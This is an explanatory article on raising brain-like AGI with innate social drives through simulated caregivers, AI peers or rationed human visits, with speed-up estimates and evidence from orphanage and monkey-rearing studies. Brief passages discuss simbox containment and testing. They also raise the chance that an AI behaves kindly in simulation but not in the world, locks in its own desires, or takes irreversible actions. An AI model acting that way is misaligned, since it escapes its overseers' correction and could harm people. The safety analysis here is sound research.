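# Simulated caregivers and social partners for an AI raised at accelerated speed

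## Brain-like AI and the proposal to raise it in simulation

Brain-like AI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and develop desires in roughly the way a human brain does. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who mainly studies this idea, calls using such a system safely an open technical problem in his preprint *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. Some proposed solutions draw on how people come to care about one another. Engineers would give the AI something like a human infant's inborn social feelings and then let it grow up around others. Some proponents would raise it in a computer simulation.

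The proposal applies only if general AI is built like a brain. Many researchers think that language models, the programs trained on huge quantities of text that run today's chatbots, will become general AI without a brain-like design. Byrnes thinks they are wrong, and the rest of his argument depends on a particular view of what a brain is.

### A brain in two parts

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. According to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, the learning part consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will turn out. At birth it can do almost none of this, like an artificial neural network whose settings are still random numbers. The steering part, which is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules fixed by evolution and changes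 little over a lifetime. It runs the reflexes an animal needs from birth and supplies reward, the signal that strengthens some patterns of thought and behaviour in the learning part and weakens others.

Reward of this kind has to come before the outcomes that matter to evolution, because an animal that learned only from dying or failing to mate would learn too late. The steering part therefore gives rewards early and often for food, warmth, play and exploration, and in humans also for attention to faces, voices and what other people are doing. On this account, different rewards lead squirrels to learn to bury nuts and humans to learn to deceive each other, although their learning machinery is much the same.

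In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes uses "innate drives" for whatever goes into the brain's calculation of reward. Innate social drives are the ones that concern other people, such as the built-in reward signals behind sympathy or the wish for approval. They exist before any learning and are much cruder than the feelings they produce. For example, there is some evidence that the human brainstem has an inborn face detector, but Byrnes notes that it detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces happen to match.

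That crudeness makes feelings like shame hard to explain. Suppose a young scientist makes a mistake in front of an older one she admires, and feels ashamed. Shame is partly a negative reward from the steering part, yet nothing in the brainstem could represent "older scientist" or "admire". Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes input from many neurons in the learning part and learns to predict one particular steering signal, such as the one for crying or for laughing. Inputs that improve the prediction stay connected, and the other connections fade. Eventually a thought alone can trigger the original response. A baby laughs at peekaboo because it detects a little danger and a lot of safety, and an adult laughs at a joke, or from nerves, because a Thought Assessor has learned which far more abstract situations have the same mixture.

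Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience, has a similar theory under another name. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he argues that the innate circuit must connect to its learned counterpart during a limited window of development, and that this works only if early life is fairly close to what the species usually encounters. Otherwise the circuit attaches to the wrong thing, as when a young bird imprints on something other than its mother. If Cannell is right, what an AI's installed drives end up being about would still depend on who or what was around during that window.

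Some evidence supports the broad division. The Asterisk essay cites Fei Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect to find specialised instructions produced by evolution. It also cites Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. The Thought Assessors are a hypothesis, and nobody has fully worked out how particular human social drives work.

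Like a brain, brain-like AI would never stop learning. This is called continual learning, and it means there is no fixed point at which training ends and use begins. According to the essay, no current AI learns in this fully continuous way.

### Why a loving home is not enough

In *Two paths forward* (revised January 2026) Byrnes distinguishes two ways of making a brain-like AI safe. Designers might decide what the AI should want and then try to make it want that. Or they might give up on specifying its goals and put their trust in the process that produces them, by copying the human social drives (he calls them social instincts) into the machine. For the second route he offers a formula, which he admits is oversimplified:

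*suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = an AI with prosocial goals and values*

Having prosocial values here means caring about others' welfare for its own sake, rather than behaving well to gain something. The AI's copy of human drives would not have to be exact. Byrnes would rather leave out the drives behind spite, rage and the lust for power. He thinks the circuit for compassion towards friends is separable from the one for enjoying others' misfortunes, so designers could strengthen the first and reduce the second to zero. He expects this to have side effects, and he allows that other pairs of good and bad drives may be inseparable.

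Byrnes argues that the second term of the formula is not enough on its own, though people new to the subject often propose simply raising the AI in a loving human family. People occasionally take in a newborn wolf or chimpanzee and give it all the affection and patient discipline a child would get, and these attempts tend to end with someone seriously injured. Raising a rock the same way would not produce anything like a child either. Since the family is the same in every case, the different outcomes must be due to innate differences between the child, the animal and the rock.

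Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Byrnes quotes at length, argues that treating an AI kindly will not make it kind unless somebody builds in that response. Children who respond to kind parents by becoming kind do so because natural selection equipped them to. An AI designed only to maximise the number of paperclips will keep that goal however kindly it is raised. The rule "become kind if treated kindly" is also harder to program than plain kindness, so anyone who could program it could already have programmed kindness directly.

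Byrnes offers the wolf and the chimpanzee as illustrations, without case histories. They support only the conclusion that good company cannot make up for missing drives. They don't show how good the company has to be when the drives are present, because neither example involves a learner with human drives and an artificial family.

Continual learning gives Byrnes another reason to doubt the power of upbringing. Programmers can choose the AI's childhood, but it will keep learning afterwards in a world they did not choose. Similarly, parents often manage to shape a child who lives at home, but after years in a distant city she settles into whatever habits suit her there. Byrnes says that, as a first approximation, people who want an AI to stay safe after a long time in the world should mostly disregard its childhood and focus on its innate drives.

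He then retracts much of this. People from very different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good life, and feral children and the children of Romanian orphanages show the effects of extreme deprivation. Perhaps with unlimited time everyone would drift to whatever way of living suited their temperament. But an AI may take irreversible actions early on, and since code is easier to alter than a brain, it may also find a way to make its childhood desires permanent. He therefore still thinks childhood is worth designing carefully.

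It also affects what kind of safety argument is available. If an AI were like a human in every respect, designers could expect it to behave as humans do. Byrnes is sure that it won't be. It probably won't have a human body or grow up in a human community, and its copied drives will be incomplete. He suggests that designers can realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for four-fifths of human social feeling. They would therefore need a theory of how drives and experience combine to make a moral adult, and he says nobody has written that textbook.

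### From the family home to the simulated world

The earliest and most literal version of the proposal considered here comes from a 2017 paper by David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly on human-like reasoning about brain-inspired AI. A few paragraphs of it suggest raising such an AI in a loving human family. As Byrnes points out, Jilk and his colleagues wanted this to happen only after researchers had worked out the human social drives and installed them in the AI. They also suspected that the AI might need drives towards social contact to become intelligent at all, as well as to become friendly.

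Jilk later argued for this in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*. Humanity has raised children for millennia and studied their development for a century, but it has no comparable experience with minds of an alien design. Since nobody can prove that an AI of this complexity is safe, he considers a familiar kind of mind the better bet. He acknowledges that the AI's makers would not know what it would eventually want, just as parents do not know what their children will want as adults. The most the makers could hope for is that one of its lasting goals would be to preserve humanity.

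One reader of that essay asked why the AI should respond to its upbringing as a well-behaved child would. Another argued that an AI with a nearly human mind could be worse than useless, since some minds very close to the human norm are paranoid or deluded, and an AI like that would produce delusions millions of times faster. Byrnes commented that anyone persuaded by Jilk should first find out how human social drives work, in enough detail to write them as code. The 2017 paper had four authors, one of whom has since abandoned its framing, partly because those drives are so hard to reverse-engineer and partly because humans behave badly once they leave the social setting that restrains them.

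Byrnes thinks that raising a brain-like AI in a human family would probably work if the AI had the right drives. He doubts that this is practical, mainly because the AI might live a thousand times faster than the family.

Cannell proposes raising AI entirely inside a "simbox" (short for simulation sandbox), a closed virtual world in which artificial agents are born, grow up, cooperate, compete and die while their makers watch from outside. He imagines simboxes at several levels of complexity. The simplest is a text adventure run by a language model. Each agent types what it wants to do or say, and the model describes what the agent then perceives. A more complex version would resemble Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build in an open landscape. The most elaborate would be a full virtual world like the one in the film *The Matrix*, but with a fantasy setting in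 which magic replaces technology.

The agents in these worlds start out selfish. They are driven at first by what Cannell calls empowerment, roughly keeping one's future options open and having influence over what happens, and this drive leads them to learn. As they learn, they have to predict the other inhabitants, so they form models of what others want, and innate circuits then connect those models to the agent's own goals. If all goes well, the agent is altruistic by the time it grows up. The timing matters because an agent that turns altruistic too early may learn poorly and misjudge what others want, while one that turns too late may already be both powerful and selfish.

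Byrnes guesses that Cannell has something like five innate social reactions in mind, where Byrnes would expect thirty. Cannell replied in the same exchange that reverse-engineering these mechanisms, then testing and improving them in simulation, is much of the research project.

An AI in a simbox would live partly among other learning agents. Cannell estimates that a cluster of a thousand graphics processors might run between a hundred and a thousand such agents at real-time speed or better, provided they share most of their memory. He considers a large speed-up less likely than Byrnes does. The simulation would generate the other characters the same way it generates the landscape, by predicting what would plausibly be there. Cannell thinks large populations are fairly easy to fake this way, and that even a world with only one real learner could be useful.

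Living people have a smaller part. Human authors would design the worlds and their belief systems, and panels of human judges would secretly score how the agents treat one another. The agents are not supposed to discover that they live in a simulation. Cannell also allows for avatars, characters controlled by real people, to help guide the training of the first agents. He thinks some participation of this kind may be necessary to get the first population started, but he is wary of it because human players bring their own motives. He does not otherwise specify what the avatars would do.

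A simbox is meant more for testing AIs than for raising them. The tests are meant to show which designs for a mind produce altruistic agents. In one of them, the winner of a game must choose between keeping power over the world and giving up its own life to bring everyone else back. Once a design has passed, its makers might train it one final time outside the simbox. In that case, the AI that people eventually met would have had a different childhood from the AIs in the tests. Byrnes strongly supports simbox testing as an extra layer of protection on top of a theory of why the AI should turn out well. He would not rely on it alone, because the same training could produce a kind agent in the simulated world and an unkind one in the real world.

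The idea of a simulated world built mainly to bring an AI up well comes from a less formal source, a reader's comment on Byrnes's post. The commenter pointed out that babies seem to learn better from interaction than from watching, and suggested building a crude "loving family" simulator in which the AI could grow up at its own speed. Byrnes replied that he did not see what the simulator would contain, since he had thought the point of a family was the presence of an actual human with human values. The commenter then described a game-like environment whose other inhabitants are already kind. An AI that grew up well among them could become one of the kind inhabitants for the next generation, and so on, while people monitored the rewards and the state of the world instead of responding to every action. The commenter called the plan very flawed but possible. Someone else supposed that the inhabitants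 might be copies of human behaviour, recorded from players of cooperative online games or from children's team sports.

### What exists and what does not

Most of what these proposals need does not exist. Nobody has built a brain-like AI. Nobody has a list of human social drives that an engineer could install, although Byrnes reports in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that he has made good progress towards one, with a great deal still to do. Nobody has raised an AI with such drives, in a simbox or anywhere else, and the loving-family simulator has only been discussed in an exchange of comments. The simulated companions are the closest to being available, since language models can already run a text game and speak for its characters.

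How hard it would be to provide company for the AI depends on what an AI with human-like drives would need from others, and how much of that something other than a human could provide. The evidence has to be indirect. It comes from children, animals that grew up with unusual companions, and present-day AI systems that learned with artificial partners. There are three proposed substitutes for an ordinary human family. The AI could grow up among simulated people whose words and actions are generated by a language model. It could grow up with AI peers, who would be learners of its own kind living in the same world at the same speed. Or it could have limited contact with real people, through occasional live visits and recordings.

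## Why a fast upbringing leaves little room for people

All three substitutes for a human family address the problem of speed. An AI running on computer chips might live through a year while its human parents put in a day's work, and parents that slow cannot bring it up in the ordinary way. How much this matters depends mostly on how fast the AI would live and how many hours of live human company it would need, neither of which is known.

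The speed-up factor, S, is the number of hours that pass for the AI inside the simulation (lived time) for each hour that passes for people outside (clock time). At S = 1,000, twenty years of lived time take 7.3 days of clock time. If a person visited for one hour of clock time without slowing the simulation, the visit would last almost six weeks for the AI.

### Where the figure of a thousand comes from

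Byrnes gets S = 1,000 by comparing chips with neurons. A chip running at two gigahertz can switch every half a nanosecond. He thinks, with low confidence, that most operations in a neuron are accurate to about five milliseconds, which would make the chip around ten million times faster. But a brain has billions of neurons working simultaneously, and engineers may be much worse at dividing the same work among chips. Byrnes assumes they could be 10,000 times worse, which still leaves a speed-up of 1,000, or twenty years of life in about a week.

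The 10,000 is a guess, and Byrnes adds that the real speed-up could be much lower or even higher. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which he cites for the details, he gives a 75% probability that one high-end gaming computer of early 2023 could run an AI with the abilities of a great scientist at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making the program efficient. He reasons that the brain does at most about 100 trillion useful operations a second and that the computer's graphics card does nearly as many. On those figures, S is only 1. To reach 1,000, a team would have to spread a single mind over roughly 1,200 such cards, with no delay in passing signals between them.

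Byrnes also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, enough to cancel the whole speed-up. Researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force. Or the brain might hold far more information than he thinks. He first estimated that it holds no more than 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of a man said to have memorised thousands of books.

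His other estimates are longer than the one-week figure. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects a brain-like AI to take a couple of weeks to train from random settings to adult ability. Elsewhere he guesses months, and supposes the AI would read, think and watch videos ten to a hundred times faster than a person.

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a critic objects to estimating an AI's speed from its chip's clock speed. The clock may tick every nanosecond, but no useful step of a calculation finishes in one tick. On the A100, a chip made for AI, a large matrix multiplication that uses the hardware well takes about 100 microseconds. A language model has to do about 200 of these in sequence to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), so each token takes about 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second.

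Engineers have since far exceeded that limit, but the reasoning behind it still holds. The speed of thought depends on how many steps must run one after another and how long each step takes, and nobody knows how many such steps a brain-like AI would need for one second of experience. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to the critic that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection could run a network about a million times faster than a brain, but would need an enormous amount of silicon. The critic answered that signals would take longer to cross such a large area of silicon, so the clock would have to slow down.

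Cannell expects a large cluster to run many minds at about human speed, rather than one mind much faster, because fetching data from memory is slow. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he points out that graphics processors of 2022 could do about a thousand operations in the time they needed to fetch one byte. They are efficient only when they use each number they fetch many times, and the easiest way to arrange that is to run many copies of the same mind at once. Hardware that stores and computes in the same place, as the brain does, would remove this limit, but Cannell expects it to come after the first general AI.

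He would still shorten the upbringing, but by running a hundred copies of the AI at once and pooling what they learned, so that together they had twenty years of experience in about ten weeks. If he is right, S stays near 1 and people can talk to each copy normally. The difficulty would then be finding enough people and making the pooling work.

### What live company adds to the clock

The clock time of an upbringing, T, is roughly

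*T = L/S + H/k*

where L is the lived time, H is the hours of live human contact, and k is the number of copies of the AI that talk to different people at the same time. A faster computer shrinks the first term. It does nothing for the second, because people talk at their own pace and the simulation has to slow to that pace whenever one of them is present. (The formula counts the hours of contact twice, since they are also part of L. The error is five hours at S = 1,000 and three weeks at S = 10, which is too little to change the picture.)

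Byrnes specifies only thousands of hours of contact. Suppose H is 5,000. Over twenty lived years, that is 41 minutes a day, far less company than most children have. The labor would also be cheap, at about two and a half years' work for one full-time employee. But with a single copy of the AI and visitors working in shifts around the clock, 5,000 hours take 208 days, so an upbringing that would otherwise last a week takes seven months. The table gives the clock time, in days, for an upbringing of twenty lived years.

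| Speed-up factor | No live contact | 5,000 hours, one copy | 5,000 hours, ten copies | 5,000 hours, a hundred copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1,000 | 7 | 216 | 28 | 9 |
| S = 100 | 73 | 281 | 94 | 75 |
| S = 10 | 731 | 939 | 751 | 733 |

At S = 10 the problem nearly disappears. The upbringing takes two years regardless, and with ten copies, fitting in all the visits adds three weeks. With one copy, human contact takes more than half of the total time only when S is above 35. The threshold rises to 350 with ten copies and 3,500 with a hundred.

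The result is just as sensitive to H. If the AI needed people for eight hours of every lived day, which a child with an attentive family might have, H would be about 58,000. At S = 1,000, that means almost seven years of clock time with one copy, eight months with ten, and a month with a hundred.

### The argument from competition

A delay of seven months is not obviously a reason to leave people out. Byrnes thinks it might be, because developers will be racing one another. His argument has four premises:

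1. A large speed-up is technically feasible.
2. At that speed, live human contact takes up most of the clock time.
3. Developers will need many training runs before they get the AI they want.
4. Teams that take longer will lose to teams that have decided, rightly or wrongly, that human contact is unnecessary.

He concludes that developers should look for a way, if one exists, to produce an AI with prosocial motives using very little or no live contact.

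The doubts about hardware make a large speed-up seem less feasible, but this may be temporary. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes asks why anyone would run a year-long training when they could spend a few months making the program faster and then run the same training in much less time. On this view, developers will work to raise a low S, and Cannell's memory limit would hold them back only until better hardware arrived.

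Developers could pause the simulation while a visitor talks, so that the AI doesn't sit through a quarter of an hour of silence each time the visitor takes a second to think. Pausing wouldn't save any clock time, since the formula already assumes that the AI waits. But a team could use the gaps in one AI's conversations to run other upbringings on the same hardware. It could then raise many AIs in parallel and waste very little computing power, though each AI would still take seven months to grow up.

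Running copies of the AI in parallel saves clock time, and Byrnes raises the possibility. Ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour, after which the developers would merge the changes in the copies' connections. He guesses that the AI would learn nearly as much as from ten conversations in a row, especially if the conversations covered different topics. In ordinary machine learning, many copies of a network similarly process different examples at once and then pool their corrections. But those copies usually pool after every small step, so they never drift far apart. An hour of experience in a mind that learns continuously is a much larger step, and nobody has a brain-like AI to test such a merge on.

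It is also easier to see how merging would work for facts than for relationships. A child who has ten talks with her grandmother gets more out of the tenth because of the other nine. By then they may have a promise to keep or a quarrel to make up. If ten copies of the AI each talk to a stranger, they have ten first meetings, and the merged AI remembers being in ten places at once. The developers could let each copy keep the same visitors for all 500 of its hours, which is long enough to get to know someone, but they would then have to combine ten partly developed minds with different histories.

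Cannell worries that minds that share too much would become too similar, turning into a hive mind that explores too few ways of thinking. He suggests putting the copies of one mind into separate worlds so that they never meet. The main thing that would then seem unnatural from inside a world is how quickly some of its inhabitants learned.

The need for many training runs multiplies any delay. If developers must test five designs in sequence to learn from each one, the runs take five weeks without human visits and almost three years with visits to a single copy. With ten copies, the total is under five months. The developers could also leave people out of the early runs and bring them in only for a promising design. Similarly, Cannell's simboxes require only one additional run, the final one outside the simbox. This approach suits human contact less well, because developers would learn nothing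 about what people contribute from runs without them.

However, a team that spent seven months on a successful upbringing would not have to repeat it for each AI it later put to work. Byrnes compares a trained brain-like AI to a skilled adult who could be copied a thousand times and sent to a thousand different jobs. Each copy would need some training for its own job but would not need a second childhood.

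A team could also accept the delay. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that going slowly on purpose would require one group or consortium to be far ahead of everyone else, keep its algorithms secret, and use up its lead on testing and other precautions. He thinks this could realistically gain months, not years. A wait of 216 days might use up the entire lead, but 28 days probably would not.

Byrnes's pessimism here depends on his belief that brain-like AI will need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train it as soon as they knew how. If it needs hundreds of expensive chips, as Cannell expects, there would be fewer competitors and they would find it easier to agree to wait. Byrnes fears that a careless team could finish first with an AI that nobody could trust, and that this AI could do irreversible things before a careful team was ready, even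 if finishing first did the careless team little good.

The argument from competition is therefore strong against a full-time human family but fairly weak against a few thousand hours of visits, if merging works at least moderately well. If merging fails, even 41 minutes a day adds seven months. Byrnes hopes to make H very small, partly by having the AI watch people on video, which it can play at any speed. The developers could also avoid the second term of the formula by giving the AI non-human company.

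### Simulated people have a speed limit too

AI peers would keep pace with the AI. Simulated people might not, because there is a limit to how fast language models can generate text. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 3.3 tokens a second. To keep up an ordinary conversation, each simulated speaker would have to produce about 33 tokens a second at S = 10 and 3,300 at S = 1,000.

Large models do not yet reach the higher figure. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the chipmaker Cerebras was running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), at 981 tokens a second. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the speed and found it was 6.7 times that of the next-fastest cloud provider, which used ordinary graphics processors, and 23 times the median.

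The blogger Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who put the company's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at over 1,200 tokens a second in February 2026. In June he got at least 500 a second from one of Google's Gemma models on Nvidia's service. The fastest speed he reports is 17,000 tokens a second, for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on a chip from the Canadian startup Taalas. Dividing each speed by the rate of ordinary speech, in tokens a second, gives the highest S at which one simulated speaker could keep up.

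| Language model and service | Tokens per second | Highest S for one speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median speed | about 43 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest on graphics processors | about 146 | 44 |
| Gemma on Nvidia's service | at least 500 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 294 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 360 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 5,100 |

These figures are for speech alone. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a simulated mother who produced ten tokens of thought for every token she spoke would reach about a tenth of the S in the table. Generating her gestures and actions would slow her further. Simulating several characters at once is less of a problem, because each can run on its own hardware.

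A slow simulated person is much less of a problem than a slow human, however, because the developers can pause the simulated world until the reply is ready without the AI noticing. Suppose simulated companions talk for eight hours of every lived day, and the simulation runs at S = 1,000 the rest of the time. With Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras, the twenty years would take 13 days instead of 7. If the model reasoned at length before it spoke, they would take about three months. At the median speed for the same model, they would take more than six months even without the reasoning, nearly as long as 5,000 hours of visits from real people. Simulated companions can therefore save a lot of time compared with human company, but this depends on unusually fast hardware.

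Companies are under commercial pressure to build that hardware. *Ultra high interactivity on NVIDIA* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports that customers pay extra for "fast modes" and that leading laboratories such as OpenAI are evaluating chips designed for quick responses. Part of the demand comes from live voice assistants, whose users notice delays.

For now, gaining speed means giving up ability. The model on the Taalas chip dates from July 2024, has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K2.6, and runs in a heavily compressed form. Taalas gets its speed by building one model into the hardware. A fixed model could suit a simulated companion, which might keep its memories of the AI as text, but it would not suit the AI itself, whose connections have to keep changing. The Taalas model is the only one in the table that could talk at S = 1,000 without delaying the simulation,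 and it is probably the least convincing as a person.

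## What social experience contributes to prosocial values

Children get several different things from social contact, usually from the same few people. A simulated companion might provide some of these without the others, so the table lists six separately.

| Ingredient | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent response | A reaction that depends on what the learner has just done | A baby babbles, and her father stops what he is doing and babbles back |
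| Comfort in distress | Someone notices that the learner is upset and does something that helps | A toddler falls over, and his grandmother holds him until he stops crying |
| Correction and its reasons | Someone objects to what the learner did and explains why | A mother makes her son return a toy and tells him the other girl was still playing with it |
| Give-and-take between equals | Dealings with partners who have about as much power as the learner and can refuse | Two five-year-olds take turns on a swing because neither can make the other get off |
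| Models to admire and imitate | People the learner looks up to and copies, whether or not they know it | A girl starts sharing her lunch because her older cousin does |
| Approval that can be won or lost | A good opinion of the learner that rises and falls with what the learner does | A boy owns up to breaking a window, and his coach thinks better of him |

The ingredients overlap. Comfort is one form of contingent response, and a child who is corrected usually loses some approval. But a partner can provide one ingredient without another. The hero of a film is a model for viewers but can't comfort them. An aunt who is delighted by everything her nephew does gives him plenty of approval, but he can't lose it by behaving badly.

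The evidence that these ingredients shape values is uneven. Babies notice whether people respond to them. In Edward Tronick's "still-face" experiments, first published in 1978, a mother kept looking at her baby but stopped reacting for a few minutes. The baby typically tried to win her back, then turned away. This suggests that infants want people to respond to what they do, but not that they need this to grow up kind. The classic argument for give-and-take is Jean Piaget's, from the 1930s. He thought children learned fairness mainly from one another, because they have to agree on rules with their equals, whereas an adult can impose them.

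Correction matters more under some theories of morality than others. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes defines norms by how people comply, enforce, and comment on one another's conduct. The prevailing theory is that humans inherit mental machinery specialised for rules, but Heyes argues for a cultural origin. If she is right, engineers could not build in a grasp of norms along with the AI's other drives, and its companions would have to teach more of it.

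### Children without a steady caregiver

Comfort in distress has the strongest evidence, because researchers have run a randomised trial that bears on it. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project recruited 136 children between 6 and 30 months old from the city's six institutions for young children. Their parents had abandoned them, and in institutions of this kind a few staff look after large groups, so a child often has no consistent caregiver. The researchers drew names from a hat to assign half of the children to foster families and half to the usual care (Wade, Zeanah and colleagues, 2019, *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*). Another 72 children of the same age, who had never lived in an institution, served as a comparison group.

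The children's average age at the draw was 22 months, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The foster families had more help than most parents get, from a social worker who encouraged them to attend to each child's physical and psychological needs.

*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) assessed the children again at age 12, this time for callous-unemotional traits, which means little guilt, remorse, empathy or concern for others. High scores in childhood predict aggression and later antisocial behaviour, although the traits can change. Children who had lived in institutions scored significantly higher than those who never had, according to Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath*.

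The effect of foster care was less clear. When the researchers used the full range of scores, the two randomised groups did not differ reliably. When they counted only children above a cut-off for high traits, they found a 7.2-fold difference in favour of foster care (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023, *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*). Both results can be true if foster care did little for most children but prevented some of the worst outcomes. However, the groups were small. Wade and colleagues' sample had 48 children from usual care and 50 from foster care at that age, so a few more children above the cut-off in either group would change the ratio a great deal.

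The benefit was clearest in boys. Boys in foster care had lower callous-unemotional scores at age 12. The researchers had filmed caregivers with the children at 30 and 42 months and rated the caregivers' warmth and their response when a child was distressed. The response to distress statistically accounted for the difference in the boys' scores, but warmth did not.

If this is right, responding to distress is a harder test for a simulated caregiver than friendliness. A character can be cheerful and affectionate without paying much attention to anyone, but to respond to distress it has to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and do something that helps. This result is the least secure of the three, because it comes from only the boys in an already small sample and because the researchers assigned families at random, but not responsiveness. The more responsive caregivers may have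 differed in other ways, or may have had children who were easier to soothe.

The trial probably understates the effect of having a family. The researchers had a policy of not interfering with the children in usual care. According to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, most of these children stayed in institutions until they were at least five, but many were living in some kind of family by age 12. The trial therefore compared joining a family early with joining one later more often than with never joining one.

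Some effects of early care appeared only when life became difficult. Wade and colleagues counted stressful events in the children's lives at 12 and measured aggression and rule-breaking at 16. Each additional event was associated with a rise of about 0.18 standard deviations in the usual-care group and 0.02 in the foster-care group. For events the child could not have caused, such as a death in the family, the figures were 0.32 and 0.05. The margins of error for the two groups overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the pattern is real, two AIs with different upbringings might behave equally well in a calm simulated world and differ only after something goes wrong. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* also reports that the foster-care group was less irritable at 16.

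The trial can't isolate the effect of any one ingredient, because a child who moves from an institution to a family gains all of them at once, along with more toys, talk and attention. It also measured callousness, and a child who isn't callous doesn't necessarily care much about others. Still, these children had human drives, and a better early environment made some of them less callous, which is good evidence that drives alone are not enough. The trial doesn't show that the caregiver has to be human, because it didn't test any other kind.

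### A caregiver that does not respond

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, gave infant rhesus monkeys another kind of caregiver. In *The Nature of Love* (1958), he described taking them from their mothers soon after birth and giving each one two artificial mothers, one a bare wire frame and the other covered in soft terry cloth. Four of the infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one. Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother. Those who fed from the wire mother went to it for milk and then returned to the cloth one.

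The cloth mother also made the infants braver. When Harlow put a drum-beating mechanical teddy bear in the cage, they ran to the cloth mother and clung to it, and after a while some calmed down enough to inspect the toy. In an unfamiliar room, they explored when the cloth mother was there. Without it, many crouched on the floor, rocked and cried.

An object that did nothing could therefore provide some comfort by being soft and familiar, but not much else. Monkeys in Harlow's laboratory that grew up with only artificial mothers rocked and clutched themselves, were fearful or aggressive with other monkeys, and mostly failed to mate. Many of the females that had infants ignored or attacked them. These monkeys also lacked playmates, so their unresponsive mothers may not have been the only cause.

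In 1975, William Mason and Gershon Berkson reported that infant monkeys whose cloth mother moved around the cage did not develop the habitual rocking that was common when it stood still. The movement gave the infants something to follow, avoid and adjust to, although moving is not the same as responding to them.

*Social environmental effects on gene regulation* (Tung and Gilad, 2013) describes another comparison, in which some infant monkeys grew up with their mothers, some with only other infants, and some with a cloth-covered hot-water bottle and a short daily period with other infants. The researchers later housed all of them together. Those raised without mothers were ill more often and made more repetitive, purposeless movements. Several hundred genes in their blood cells were also at least twice or at most half as active as in the monkeys raised with mothers, although this part of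 the study had only four or five animals in each group.

A character run by a language model would have a major advantage over a cloth mother, because it could answer. Harlow's results are therefore a stronger argument against using recordings as a caregiver than against using simulated people. They also show that a substitute can't be judged only by whether it comforts an infant. The infants ran to the cloth mother and calmed down, which would have looked like success, but the worst failures appeared years later, when the monkeys had to deal with mates and infants of their own.

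### Why ordinary families seem to matter so little

Studies of twins and adopted children seem to point the other way. Byrnes discusses them at length in *Heritability* (2025) and relies on them when he explains adult personality mainly by innate drives. These studies divide the differences between people into three parts. Slate Star Codex's *Non-Shared Environment Doesn’t Just Mean Schools And Peers* (2016) explains that one part is heritable, one comes from the environment that twins share, such as parents and neighbourhood, and the third is everything else.

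The simplest calculation starts from how alike twins are. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let A be the share of the variation that is due to genes, C the share due to the common environment, and E the rest. The correlation between identical twins is then A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins is A/2 + C. Solving for each part gives

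*A = 2(r₁ − r₂), C = 2r₂ − r₁, E = 1 − r₁*

where r₁ is the correlation for identical twins and r₂ the correlation for fraternal twins. If r₁ is 0.45 and r₂ is 0.23, for example, then A is 0.44, C is 0.01 and E is 0.55. Results for adult personality usually look something like this. Adoption studies agree: unrelated children who grow up in the same home are, as adults, hardly more alike in personality than strangers.

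This is a serious objection to the idea that upbringing forms character. If patient parents reliably produced kinder adults than impatient ones, C should be well above zero. By the same reasoning, developers might spend years making a good simulated family slightly better and gain almost nothing.

But C measures how much of the variation in a group comes from differences between its homes, so it depends on how different those homes are. Why Evolution Is True's *How much variation in human behavior* (2021) gives the example of height in Japan. Height is usually highly heritable, but it was probably less so in Japan just after the Second World War, because some people ate much better than others. As nutrition improved, average height rose by three to four inches in about thirty years.

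Having no caregiver could have an enormous effect on a child and still go undetected in a twin study. Suppose it lowered a child's kindness by two standard deviations, and one child in 10,000 in the study had no caregiver. This would add p(1 − p)d² to the variance, where p is the proportion of such children and d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The result is 0.0004, or 0.04% of the total. If half the children had no caregiver, the same effect would account for half of all the variation. Actual twin and adoption studies contain hardly any children without a caregiver, because twins in such studies mostly live with their parents and adoption agencies screen adoptive families.

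The twin studies and the Bucharest trial are therefore compatible. Perhaps a child needs a certain amount of reasonably good care, and anything beyond that makes little difference to adult personality. If so, simulated caregivers would only have to provide that much. But nobody knows where the threshold is or whether a simulated person could reach it, because neither kind of study included wholly artificial families. The Bucharest findings also stop at age 16, while the twin studies concern adults, so some of the harm might still fade.

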